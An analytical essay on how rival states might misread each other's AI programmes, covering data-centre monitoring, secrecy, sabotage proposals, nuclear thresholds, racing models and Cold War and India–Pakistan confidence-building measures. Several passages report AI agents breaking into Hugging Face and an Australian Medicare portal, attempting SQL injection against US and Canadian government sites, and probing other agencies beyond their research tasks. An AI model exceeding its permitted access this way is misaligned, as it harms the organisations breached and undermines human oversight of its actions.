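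Tighter security might mean that a laboratory has made a breakthrough. It may also be an overdue improvement, since AI Frontiers called security at American laboratories "shockingly lax" in August 2025, or be meant to stop models from escaping. Inc. Russia reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, OpenAI added new ways to halt dangerous tasks and set up a round-the-clock response system. To a rival state, these measures could easily look like a programme moving to a war footing.

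### Released models and DeepSeek's surprise

A released model is the best public evidence of how far an AI programme has advanced, because anyone can test it. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned through problems step by step and came close to the best American reasoning models. AI Frontiers says R1 cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models and needed much less infrastructure, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. A week later Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion in a day.

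R1 was a missed signal. AI Frontiers quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which said that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". The Cipher Brief inferred that American intelligence had not moved from initial research to a warning. That is plausible, but the officials may instead have overlooked a warning or never received it.

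DeepSeek had publicly previewed the model in November 2024 and published a detailed report on the underlying system in December. These clues were easier to pick out afterwards, as Wohlstetter argued of the clues before Pearl Harbor. An analyst who ranked laboratories by their chips would have had little reason to look closely at DeepSeek, because American export controls limited the chips it could buy.

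Outsiders still know little about DeepSeek's resources. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* starts from a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder and tries to estimate what the company could achieve with its reported computing power.

R1 also shows why a release establishes only a minimum level of capability. A company may have a better model that it has not released, and in 2026 there were several reasons to hold one back.

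### Withheld models and what stays unseen

IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* describes IM1, an internal OpenAI research prototype that was the main model behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's 26 August report on the incident described IM1's role. If the agents had not broken into Hugging Face, a foreign government might never have heard of IM1.

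In November it was also unclear when OpenAI would release GPT-6.2 Astra. A rival could suppose that the model was unsafe or unfinished, or that the government wanted it first. OpenAI gives its cyber models to selected users, including NATO and agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Restricting access may be a sensible precaution against criminals, but a state that is not on the list sees its adversaries using an AI system it cannot test, just as it would if the system were part of a secret military programme. OpenAI has begun to let independent researchers examine its internal work, but according to Inc. Russia one group, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

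An algorithmic advance is the hardest thing for a rival to see. If a laboratory finds a way to get the same result with half the computing, its data centre still looks the same. In AI Frontiers' example of a missed warning, American spies fail to notice that China has adopted a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares detecting superintelligence with detecting the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949. American and British weather aircraft carried paper filters that picked up radioactive particles from the explosion, but some senior officials in Washington would not believe the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw more evidence. Superintelligence would probably leave no such physical trace, and the essay suggests that even the people who built it might not recognise it immediately.

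AI Frontiers raises three difficulties besides the poor match between buildings and progress. Progress may come in bursts that end before a rival understands them. The work is spread over many companies and sites, with at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone. And a spy who learns how far a state has got may also bring home the means of catching up, so that state has reason to treat monitoring as theft.

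The critique recommends watching more indicators, including algorithms, talent and energy. That would have helped with DeepSeek. But extra indicators reduce errors only if they add independent evidence, and hiring and energy use mostly rise along with the data centres. Research papers and tests of released models look more useful, since they sometimes contradict what a rival would infer from the data centres.

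### When agents entered government systems

In 2026 AI agents also left traces in government computers that nobody had told them to break into. Early on 19 June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a portal where Services Australia, a government agency, publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. There it retrieved both public and non-public files.

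Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what followed, using emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the Australians until 10 September, when it used an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

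The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September. When journalists asked whether a state was responsible, he replied, "There is no suggestion of foreign actors here," according to The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?*. The government's first public attribution was to OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed. But the Australians had not had to identify the source themselves. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that their investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

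For a while it was unclear whether the OpenAI agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found from archived code that the portal sent visitors to an entry point that required no password. The files the agent wrote might have been charts that the site generated automatically. An OpenAI email, later made public, makes this less likely. In it, OpenAI said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read parts of internal program files, and had created a small test file.

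Transluce, a research laboratory in San Francisco, found similar activity elsewhere. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* describes more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, apparently looking for an answer about school counsellors and bullying. When that failed, the agents tried SQL injection, slipping database commands into an ordinary web request. At Library and Archives Canada they seem to have been looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Both attempts failed. According to Anews' *AI agents attempted to hack US and Canadian government websites, researchers say* (2026), related agents also probed the websites of the White House and the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, though Transluce had found no case of them obtaining non-public information.

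A security officer who had seen only the logs could reasonably have suspected a foreign intelligence service. No government is publicly known to have done so, and none of these cases is reported to have led to an accusation against another state.

That is only mildly reassuring, because the governments had few chances to get it wrong. OpenAI told the Australians, and Digital Trends' *Once again, AI agents tried to break into a government website* says that Transluce told the Canadians. Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its agents' unexpected behaviour on American government sites. When California sued OpenAI in November, it cited at least 80 incidents and said that most of the intrusions OpenAI had reported to the organisations concerned had never become public. Nobody has said what officials first thought about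 those intrusions. Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say* notes that Transluce could not confidently link all the activity it found to OpenAI.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without naming the attacker, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. A defence ministry in the same position would have had five days to guess who was responsible.

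The nearest thing to a misreading in 2026 went in the opposite direction, from technical failures to a suspicion of AI. In November, failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation authority. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible, though Mullin himself was 98 per cent certain the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that investigators traced the aviation failure to a router installation, while JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity.

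DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, notes that former officials had warned in August about unintended intrusions by AI agents. Governments now know that a break-in can be an accident. This should make them slower to blame a rival, but it also gives an excuse to a rival that did order an attack.

### No closing date

Able Archer and the Soviet alert both ended on 11 November 1983. A commander who had feared the exercise was a ruse could see by the next day that no attack had come, and his crews could unload their aircraft.

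An AI programme has no end date after which a worried government can relax. Epoch expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than twice the capacity of New Carlisle in November 2026. If nothing alarming happens when the Wisconsin site opens, the government will learn little, because somebody will probably be building a larger one by then. It also can't keep its forces on alert until AI development is over.

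A rival state has more time to think than Soviet leaders had. Even a data centre built quickly takes more than a year, so a government that sees workers clearing the land can wait for more evidence before doing anything drastic. But it gets this long warning only about the building. The model inside could improve a great deal in a few weeks with no visible change in satellite photographs.

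## Would a half-hidden AI programme provoke a rival?

Suppose the US government gathers leading AI researchers at a guarded data centre in the desert and stops them from publishing. Chinese analysts can photograph the building and count its cooling fans, but they cannot find out what the researchers are training or how close they are to finishing. The argument that this would provoke China has five premises:

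1. China's leaders believe that AI could give its owner a decisive advantage.
2. They detect the programme but cannot establish its purpose or stage.
3. The secrecy they detect raises their estimate of the danger.
4. They have a response that works better early than late.
5. An open programme would have alarmed them less.

If only the first four premises were true, China might react just as strongly to a programme it could see completely. The fifth premise is that the secrecy is to blame. The argument works the same way with the two countries swapped, or with Russia in China's place.

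The second premise is the easiest to accept, because satellites can show a data centre's size but not what its chips are doing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, however, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That could be true of a state-run site with no customers, but it is less likely if the project runs in a few halls of a company's commercial data centre.

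### Does either side think AI would be decisive?

Influential Americans have described AI as a route to military or technological dominance. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. In July 2025, President Trump introduced his AI Action Plan by calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on American defence, describes an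 imagined attack in which thousands of autonomous drones kill a government's leaders overnight.

A Chinese official who collected these remarks could conclude that Washington wanted AI in order to put China at its mercy. But technological dominance is a vaguer goal than superintelligence. When Katzke and Futerman wrote, the usual view in American politics was that the country should keep a general lead in technology, which need not involve a race to superintelligence.

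Some American strategists doubt that AGI would be decisive. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that building AGI first would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would still have to use AGI to gain wealth and weapons more cheaply than it could by other means, and it would sometimes fail.

Chinese leaders have said less about superintelligence in public. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China's AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications, and a government plan that August set targets for spreading AI through the economy. CNAS found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American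 counterparts that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will lead to superintelligence.

None of this shows what Xi's advisers tell him in private. A government might talk about factories and hospitals because it doubts superintelligence or because it wants to hide its own project.

China's leaders could also change their minds, and trying to persuade them would carry a risk. Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 430* that if policy experts convince leaders that AI will transform the world, those leaders may become more willing to attack a rival who is close to building it. Leaders who instead expect AI to spread slowly, like most technologies, will think they have time to catch up.

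Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage from AI less plausible. Delaney argues that even superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power. Command systems can stay disconnected from outside networks, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would leave enough to destroy many cities. He adds that a state might win any confrontation and still find its losses too high.

Even so, he thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He was estimating what Chinese leaders would believe later, once they had seen AI do more. The figure would be too high as a description of what they believe in 2026.

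### What the secrecy would tell a rival

Guards and silent scientists should raise a rival's estimate of the danger only if dangerous programmes are hidden more often than harmless ones, which they probably are. AI Frontiers points out that a state racing for superintelligence would want to avoid sabotage, so it would have reason to keep its work secret and spread disinformation that made it look less advanced than it was.

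But the threat of sabotage gives innocent programmes a reason to hide too. In the earlier invented example, a rival detected concealment in 80 per cent of decisive programmes and 20 per cent of innocent ones, so detecting it raised the rival's estimate from 10 to 31 per cent. Suppose governments start threatening each other's AI projects, and the owners of ordinary data centres respond by hiring guards and ending tours. If the rival now detects concealment in 90 per cent of decisive programmes and 60 per cent of innocent ones, detecting it raises the estimate only to 14 per cent. A calm analyst would allow for this change, but a frightened one might take the spread of guards as evidence that everyone was building superintelligence.

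A rival would learn more from a change in the reasons for secrecy than from ordinary commercial secrecy. If the US government merged several laboratories, the merged laboratories would no longer need to hide their work from each other. If they still published nothing, their silence would need another explanation.

### Sabotage, and whether it would buy enough time

The fourth premise requires a response that loses its value if the rival waits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed one, called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks, move on to open ones, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Each state would expect this and hold back from making such a bid. The paper argued that sabotage was easy enough for the leading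 AI powers to be in this position already, and that governments should make it more stable.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens a preventive attack on a rival that has not attacked anyone.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists some precedents, including Allied sabotage of the Nazi nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These show that governments are willing to sabotage dangerous projects, but none of the targets could have retaliated with a large nuclear attack.

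Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND were early critics of MAIM. AI Frontiers argues that the main problem is that states cannot observe each other's progress well enough, and it credits the three with identifying other problems. Delaney collected arguments from critics at RAND and elsewhere. One is that China would fear escalation, because data centres are so integrated into the American economy that an attack on them might look like an attack on the whole country. Another is that nobody can say which step should trigger sabotage. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, but a country can enlarge its training runs gradually, without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act.

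Delaney also answers the second objection well. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but the uncertainty makes Russia more careful. A state that began with small acts of sabotage could also show where its limits were before it used missiles.

Two of the RAND critics have since helped develop alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt, through measures modelled on those that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

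Sabotage would probably work better early. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres rely on components from Chinese manufacturers, and that an adversary could compromise many of them. Owners who discovered this could replace the components, so the opportunity for sabotage might not last.

The time an attack would gain is less impressive. Suppose a country's computing capacity doubles every seven months, as the record for a single site has done recently. If an attack destroyed half of that capacity and the country rebuilt at its old pace, it would recover in seven months. Destroying three-quarters would set it back fourteen months. Rebuilding might be slower because chips are scarce, but the researchers would still know what they had learned, and they would probably have a larger budget and better physical protection. Wildeford is sceptical of the whole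 approach in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

An attack that caused a seven-month delay might be enough for a rival five months behind, or for two governments about to sign an agreement. A rival three years behind would have to attack repeatedly.

### The nuclear threshold

The earlier strike threshold can be adapted to an attack on an AI programme. Suppose a government thinks that domination by its rival and a nuclear war would be equally ruinous. Let p be the probability that the programme is decisive, s the probability that an attack would stop such a programme from succeeding, and q the probability that the attack would lead to nuclear war. Leaving out smaller costs, the government gains by attacking only if

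p × s > q

The following figures are invented:

| Attack | Chance it stops the programme (s) | Chance of nuclear war (q) | Worth trying if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Missile strike | 40% | 20% | 50% |

The missile strike is four times as likely to work as the cyberattack, but a government would need to be much surer of the danger before trying it. The threat of nuclear retaliation therefore keeps the threshold for bombing high, as long as the attacker believes its target might retaliate. That threat does much less to discourage a cyberattack that nobody may ever trace.

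Hardening data centres against cyberattack can deter some rivals but push others towards missiles. Suppose it cuts a saboteur's chance of success from 10 to 1 per cent. A rival that puts p at 30 per cent would have tried a cyberattack before, and now does nothing. But a rival that puts p at 60 per cent, and had preferred a cyberattack to missiles, now gains most by using missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that, under MAIM, if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on and have a milder option than bombing.

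Governments do not know p, s or q, and an official who wants to attack can usually find a low estimate of q. In 1962, Khrushchev and Kennedy each came to think that the risk of nuclear war was too high to continue the confrontation. A leader who had convinced himself that a "limited" strike would stay limited would be more dangerous than one who was merely suspicious of his rival.

Delaney estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that China, once convinced it would lose its power, would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. He also estimates a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these by his first estimate of 70 per cent gives about 25 per cent for the whole sequence. These are one researcher's guesses, and small changes to them make a large difference. The result would range from 12.5 per cent if all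 three were 50 per cent to 73 per cent if all three were 90 per cent.

### Would openness have calmed the rival?

The fifth premise is the most doubtful. Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence and argue that those assumptions make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would have to regard an American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack the data centres and chip factories before it was finished. Openness would not reassure them, because they would fear the project's goal.

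They see three conditions under which a state could race without a significant risk of war. Its rivals might not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then it would have little reason to race. It might mislead its rivals about its progress, but its energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. Or its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

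If rivals can steal American research by spying, they can keep up and the expensive project gains little. But they have more reason to attack if they cannot steal it, so on this view avoiding a war may require accepting some leaks.

The argument depends on assumptions that Katzke and Futerman adopted from their opponents without defending. If nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence, the cases for racing and for attacking both become weaker. But the argument does show that openness reassures a rival only when the programme is harmless or visibly less advanced than the rival feared. A state that openly pursued dominance would confirm the rival's worst-case reading.

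DeepSeek's R1 is a small example of a model that caused alarm without being secret. Anyone could download it, and Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry because Americans could see how good it was.

### Trust, and what a race does with information

Katzke and Futerman think states can avoid racing because they face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. Suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table seems to swap the last two numbers, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the other state did and contradict their text.) If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability r, it can expect 10r from holding back and 1 + r from racing, so it should hold back if r is above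 1/9.

Cooperation looks easy here only because the payoff for racing alone is so low. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, cooperation would require r to be above one half. A government that found signs of a half-hidden project would lower its estimate of r, and the more its leaders expected to gain from winning, the less suspicion it would take to make them race.

More information can also make a race more dangerous, as *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) showed with a model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses how much effort to put into safety, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team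 minds another team winning safely.

Suppose two teams each think the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, and both know that the leader is ahead by 0.3. The other team can abandon safety altogether, so the leader would lose if it set its own safety level above 0.3. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the leader were ahead by 0.8, it could raise its safety level to 0.8 and the chance would be 20 per cent.

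The next table gives the average chance of disaster in this two-team version, calculated from the model's assumptions, including that capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum.

| Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that does not know even its own capability cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind, so it has less reason to take risks with safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman stressed that knowledge makes the race more dangerous, but most of the increase comes from teams learning their own capability. A government will usually know more about its own programme than about its rival's, so the last two columns are the more relevant comparison between a hidden rival and a visible one. In the first row, learning the rival's capability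 does not change the average risk, though it makes close races much more dangerous and uneven ones safer. In the second row, it raises the average by nine points.

The danger in this model is an AI accident, and teams cannot attack each other, so the model cannot show whether openness prevents attacks. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, later examined the subject for races between states. A government that wanted to reassure its rivals by publishing its progress would still have to consider whether this would show them that they were only slightly behind.

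### Racing is the likeliest response

A state needs much less evidence to race than to attack. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, with fatal results. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards that outcome as equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would race, and with these numbers it should do so whenever it puts the chance of a Chinese superintelligence above 10 per cent. Signs of a half-hidden project could easily raise its estimate from 5 to 15 per cent, which would be enough to start a race but well below the 50 per cent needed for a missile strike in the earlier example.

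There is already some evidence of racing. American officials have cited the need to stay ahead to justify spending on AI and restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The restrictions also work better if imposed early, since a country that already has the chips can keep using them. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race will intensify. But companies would be building large data centres for their customers even if China had no AI industry, so nobody can say how much of the construction is due to fear.

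Secrecy also probably does not explain whatever racing there is. American politicians worry about Chinese models that anyone can download, and Chinese planners can read American companies' announcements of new data centres. A half-hidden programme would probably add to an existing race.

Leaders are more likely to race when they expect a large prize for coming first and think they can still win it. A state that was certain to lose would gain little from spending more. In early 2025 both the United States and China could still expect to win. *AGI Memo* (2025), from SCSP, an American group that studies technological competition, judged the United States to be ahead in chips and data centres and China ahead in energy infrastructure. Fear of accidents makes racing less likely. RAND has modelled the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived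 risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation.

### Hardening has started mostly on paper

Much of the case for hardening AI programmes still consists of recommendations. According to Clark, RAND researchers proposed dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that a rival could not stop AGI by destroying a few vulnerable sites. This should make an attack less tempting by lowering s. But a state that planned to keep racing while under attack would want the same buildings, and Delaney recommends hardened data centres to anyone who would rather see the United States race than submit to MAIM. A Chinese analyst who saw an American company putting its servers underground would struggle to tell whether it wanted to deter a war or keep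 racing during one.

Katzke and Futerman note that the strictest precautions against spies would probably concentrate a project in one place, where a single attack could destroy more of it.

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel. Owners elsewhere may build stronger walls because of that attack, whether or not they are worried about a rival developing superintelligence.

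The rival could also respond by protecting its nuclear forces rather than its data centres. If China feared that American AI would find its missile submarines or disable its command systems, it would be sensible to build more missiles and separate communication lines. These would also protect it against an AI programme it had never detected. China has been enlarging its nuclear arsenal, but it has other reasons to do so, and only evidence from inside its government could show that fear of AI is driving the expansion. China would be more likely to respond this way if AI visibly improved the tracking of submarines or mobile missiles.

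### Attack remains conjecture

No government is publicly known to have attacked another state's AI programme to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. The Iranian strikes came during a war that had already begun, and show only that governments are willing to treat data centres as targets.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion. It considers how large and lasting a shift in power leaders expect, whether an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. According to Clark, the danger is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military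 advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last.

In both versions, an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI was also relatively more likely than an attack to prevent one. This reverses the usual story, in which a state that has fallen behind attacks the leader out of fear. A state that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose, and might believe that its new weapons would let it attack with little harm to itself. The half-hidden programme most at risk of attack could therefore belong to the country trying to catch up. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly, which is a reassuring precedent.

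Other writers see more danger. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Games can reveal options that planners have overlooked, but players don't suffer the consequences of a war, and those in a game built around a race to superintelligence start by accepting the first premise.

American strategists have begun to discuss attacks openly. The CNAS report of August 2026 recommended that the government use a scenario exercise to rehearse a decision to block a Chinese AGI project. Its author, Jacob Stokes, wanted officials to consider measures ranging from diplomacy to strikes on data centres. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, left out the milder options. A Chinese official who read only the headline would have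 formed a more alarming view of American thinking than one who read the recommendations, though the recommendations would not have been reassuring either.

AI Frontiers also describes a possible preemptive spiral, in which each side expects the other to attack its AI programme and so decides to attack first. But bombing China's data centres would not remove the Chinese missiles that could hit American ones. Unless the attacker could also disable its rival's means of attack, it would start a war and still lose its own data centres. The spiral is therefore less compelling than in a nuclear crisis, where a first strike might destroy the weapons aimed at the attacker. It would be more plausible in cyberspace, if the targeted data centre was also running the other side's cyber operations.

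Secrecy can also protect a programme by denying a rival the information it needs to attack. To stop a project, a saboteur must know which sites matter, where copies of the model are and how soon the work will finish. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force could not promise Kennedy that it would destroy every missile in Cuba, even with photographs of the sites. A model can be copied to another building, possibly in another country, much faster than soldiers can move a missile.

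In the formula above, secrecy may therefore raise p while lowering s. Suppose a rival discovers that a project is hiding something and raises its estimate that the project is decisive from 30 to 50 per cent. If the concealment also halves an attack's chance of success, from 40 to 20 per cent, p × s falls from 12 to 10 per cent, so the rival has less to gain by attacking even though it is more suspicious. If the chance of success falls only to 30 per cent, p × s rises to 15 per cent and an attack becomes more tempting.

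A half-hidden AI programme is most exposed to attack when its rival can find the main buildings, does not know what they are for, and believes that destroying them would be enough to stop the programme. The risk of attack is lower when the rival suspects that other sites exist. The rival can still race, because it can order more chips without knowing where those sites are.

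## Whether notice, inspection and direct contact prevent worst-case readings

A government whose programme is less dangerous than its rival fears may want the rival to know more about it. It can announce an exercise weeks ahead, let foreign officers observe it, or call the rival when the rival seems alarmed.

Advance notice gives observers a harmless explanation before the alarming signs appear. An officer who has known for six weeks that an exercise is coming is less likely to treat its lit windows, airlift and strange messages as three separate warnings.

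Notice also makes unannounced activity stronger evidence of an attack. Suppose that an attack is coming in 1 week in 1,000, and that troops gather in 90 per cent of the weeks before an attack and 10 per cent of other weeks. Suppose also that governments announce 99 per cent of their harmless exercises, while half of attackers announce a sham exercise and the rest announce nothing. The chance of attack is then 0.45 per cent when a gathering is announced and 31 per cent when it is not. But if every attacker announces a sham exercise, the chance of attack after an announced gathering is 0.9 per cent, about the same as if nobody announced anything.

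Inspectors can tell an attack from an exercise if they look for something that only an attack needs. If they would find live ammunition with 90 per cent of forces about to attack, but with only 10 per cent of forces on exercise, then finding none divides the odds of an attack by nine.

Through direct contact, a state can ask about the specific thing that frightens it, for example why a division has moved, and may be able to check the answer. A general promise of peace gives little reassurance, because an attacker would make it too.

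### What the two alliances agreed to announce

In 1975 the United States, Canada and almost every European state agreed at Helsinki to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. Talks on stricter rules opened in Stockholm in January 1984, two months after Able Archer, and succeeded in September 1986 after the Soviet Union accepted inspections on its own soil. The main terms appear in U.S. Department of State's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986):

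| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Notice | 42 days, for land exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Landings and parachute assaults | The same notice, from 3,000 troops |
| Observers | Invitations to every state, from 17,000 troops |
| More than 40,000 troops | Only if announced in the previous year's calendar |
| More than 75,000 troops | Only if announced two years ahead |
| Inspection | On the ground, from the air or both, with no right of refusal |

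The full text, the *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) from the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which ran the talks, adds the details of inspection. Inspectors could enter a country within 36 hours of asking and stay for 48 hours, but no country had to accept more than three inspections a year. They could not enter military installations, vehicles or aircraft, so they could count tanks but not check what was inside them. A government could also start an exercise without warning its own troops, and in that case it could wait until the exercise began to tell other states.

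The early record was good. Hansard (1988), the record of the British parliament, quotes a defence minister as reporting that 17 exercises in 1987 were large enough for observers. By April 1988 Warsaw Pact states had inspected four NATO exercises and NATO states had inspected five of the Pact's, and nobody had found a violation. Warsaw Pact officers complained, however, that NATO had cut its notifiable exercises from 30 to 17 in a year, partly because West Germany was keeping some divisional exercises at 10,000 to 12,000 men. The rules allowed this, and smaller exercises are less useful as cover for an invasion, but the officers still suspected concealment.

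These rules would have covered the airlift of autumn 1983 but not Able Archer itself. They applied to forces "in the field" and counted troops and tanks, while Able Archer consisted mostly of messages. They would not have covered the Soviet air alert either.

The superpowers came closer to addressing the problem in September 1989. *Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (U.S. Department of Defense) required each to give 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year in which heavy bombers took part. The notices went through risk reduction centres that the two governments had agreed in 1987 to set up. A second exercise in the same year needed no notice, and neither would Able Archer have, because its B-52 flights were only simulated. The Berlin Wall had fallen by the time the agreement took effect in January 1990, so the calm that followed is poor evidence that the notices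 worked.

### Brasstacks

India and Pakistan had no such rules in November 1986, when the Indian army began the Brasstacks exercise in the Rajasthan desert near the border. Accounts of its size range from ten to sixteen divisions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts it at more than half a million men, which would make it larger than any NATO exercise. The Indian general in charge said he was testing new ideas about mechanised warfare. Pakistani commanders saw an armoured force that could drive across the province of Sindh and cut their country in two.

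Pakistan kept its troops in the field after its own exercises ended. In January 1987 it moved armoured reserves to positions opposite the Indian state of Punjab, where India was fighting a Sikh insurgency. India then rushed troops to the Punjab border. Each government had answered an ambiguous preparation with another one, and by mid-January several hundred thousand soldiers stood on each side.

American diplomats recalled the crisis in interviews collected by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST, 2017). Grant Smith, who ran the State Department's India desk, said the Indians had lost track of a Pakistani armoured division and thought it was menacingly close to the border. American satellites showed that it was farther back, guarding possible invasion routes. The Americans told the Indians that the division was not where they thought, but did not say where it was. Robert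 Oakley, then on the National Security Council staff, said the Americans checked alarming reports for both governments and usually found that the situation was less dire than reported.

This was a good way to reassure a frightened state, because it addressed a specific fear without revealing a target. It required a third party with satellites and no stake in the dispute. Smith said people from the region later told a conference that it had helped, though he is describing the success of his own work.

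India and Pakistan agreed in early February to pull back. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India, Pakistan to Cut Forces on Border*, they would withdraw from one stretch of the border within 15 days, clear mines, close temporary airfields and lower the readiness of their navies. The agreement came before the cricket match that Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, attended with the Indian prime minister, though Oakley gave the match much of the credit.

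A smaller scare followed in early 1990, when Pakistan denounced another Indian exercise as cover for an invasion. Oakley was by then ambassador to Pakistan, and he and William Clark, his counterpart in Delhi, set up a hotline between their embassies to check rumours. The Indian army chief showed Clark his maps and later let the American defence attaché verify them. Clark and Oakley concluded that neither army was preparing for war. They worried more about politicians' speeches about Kashmir.

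In 1991 the two countries signed the *Agreement Between India and Pakistan on Advance Notice on Military Exercises*, whose stated purpose is to prevent "any crisis situation arising due to misreading of the other side's intentions". Besides giving notice, each side must avoid large manoeuvres close to the other, and if it holds them within set distances, it must not point the main force towards the other country. The rule on direction is the cleverer one because it doesn't rely on commanders telling the truth about their intentions. Tanks facing away from the border would lose time turning round before an attack.

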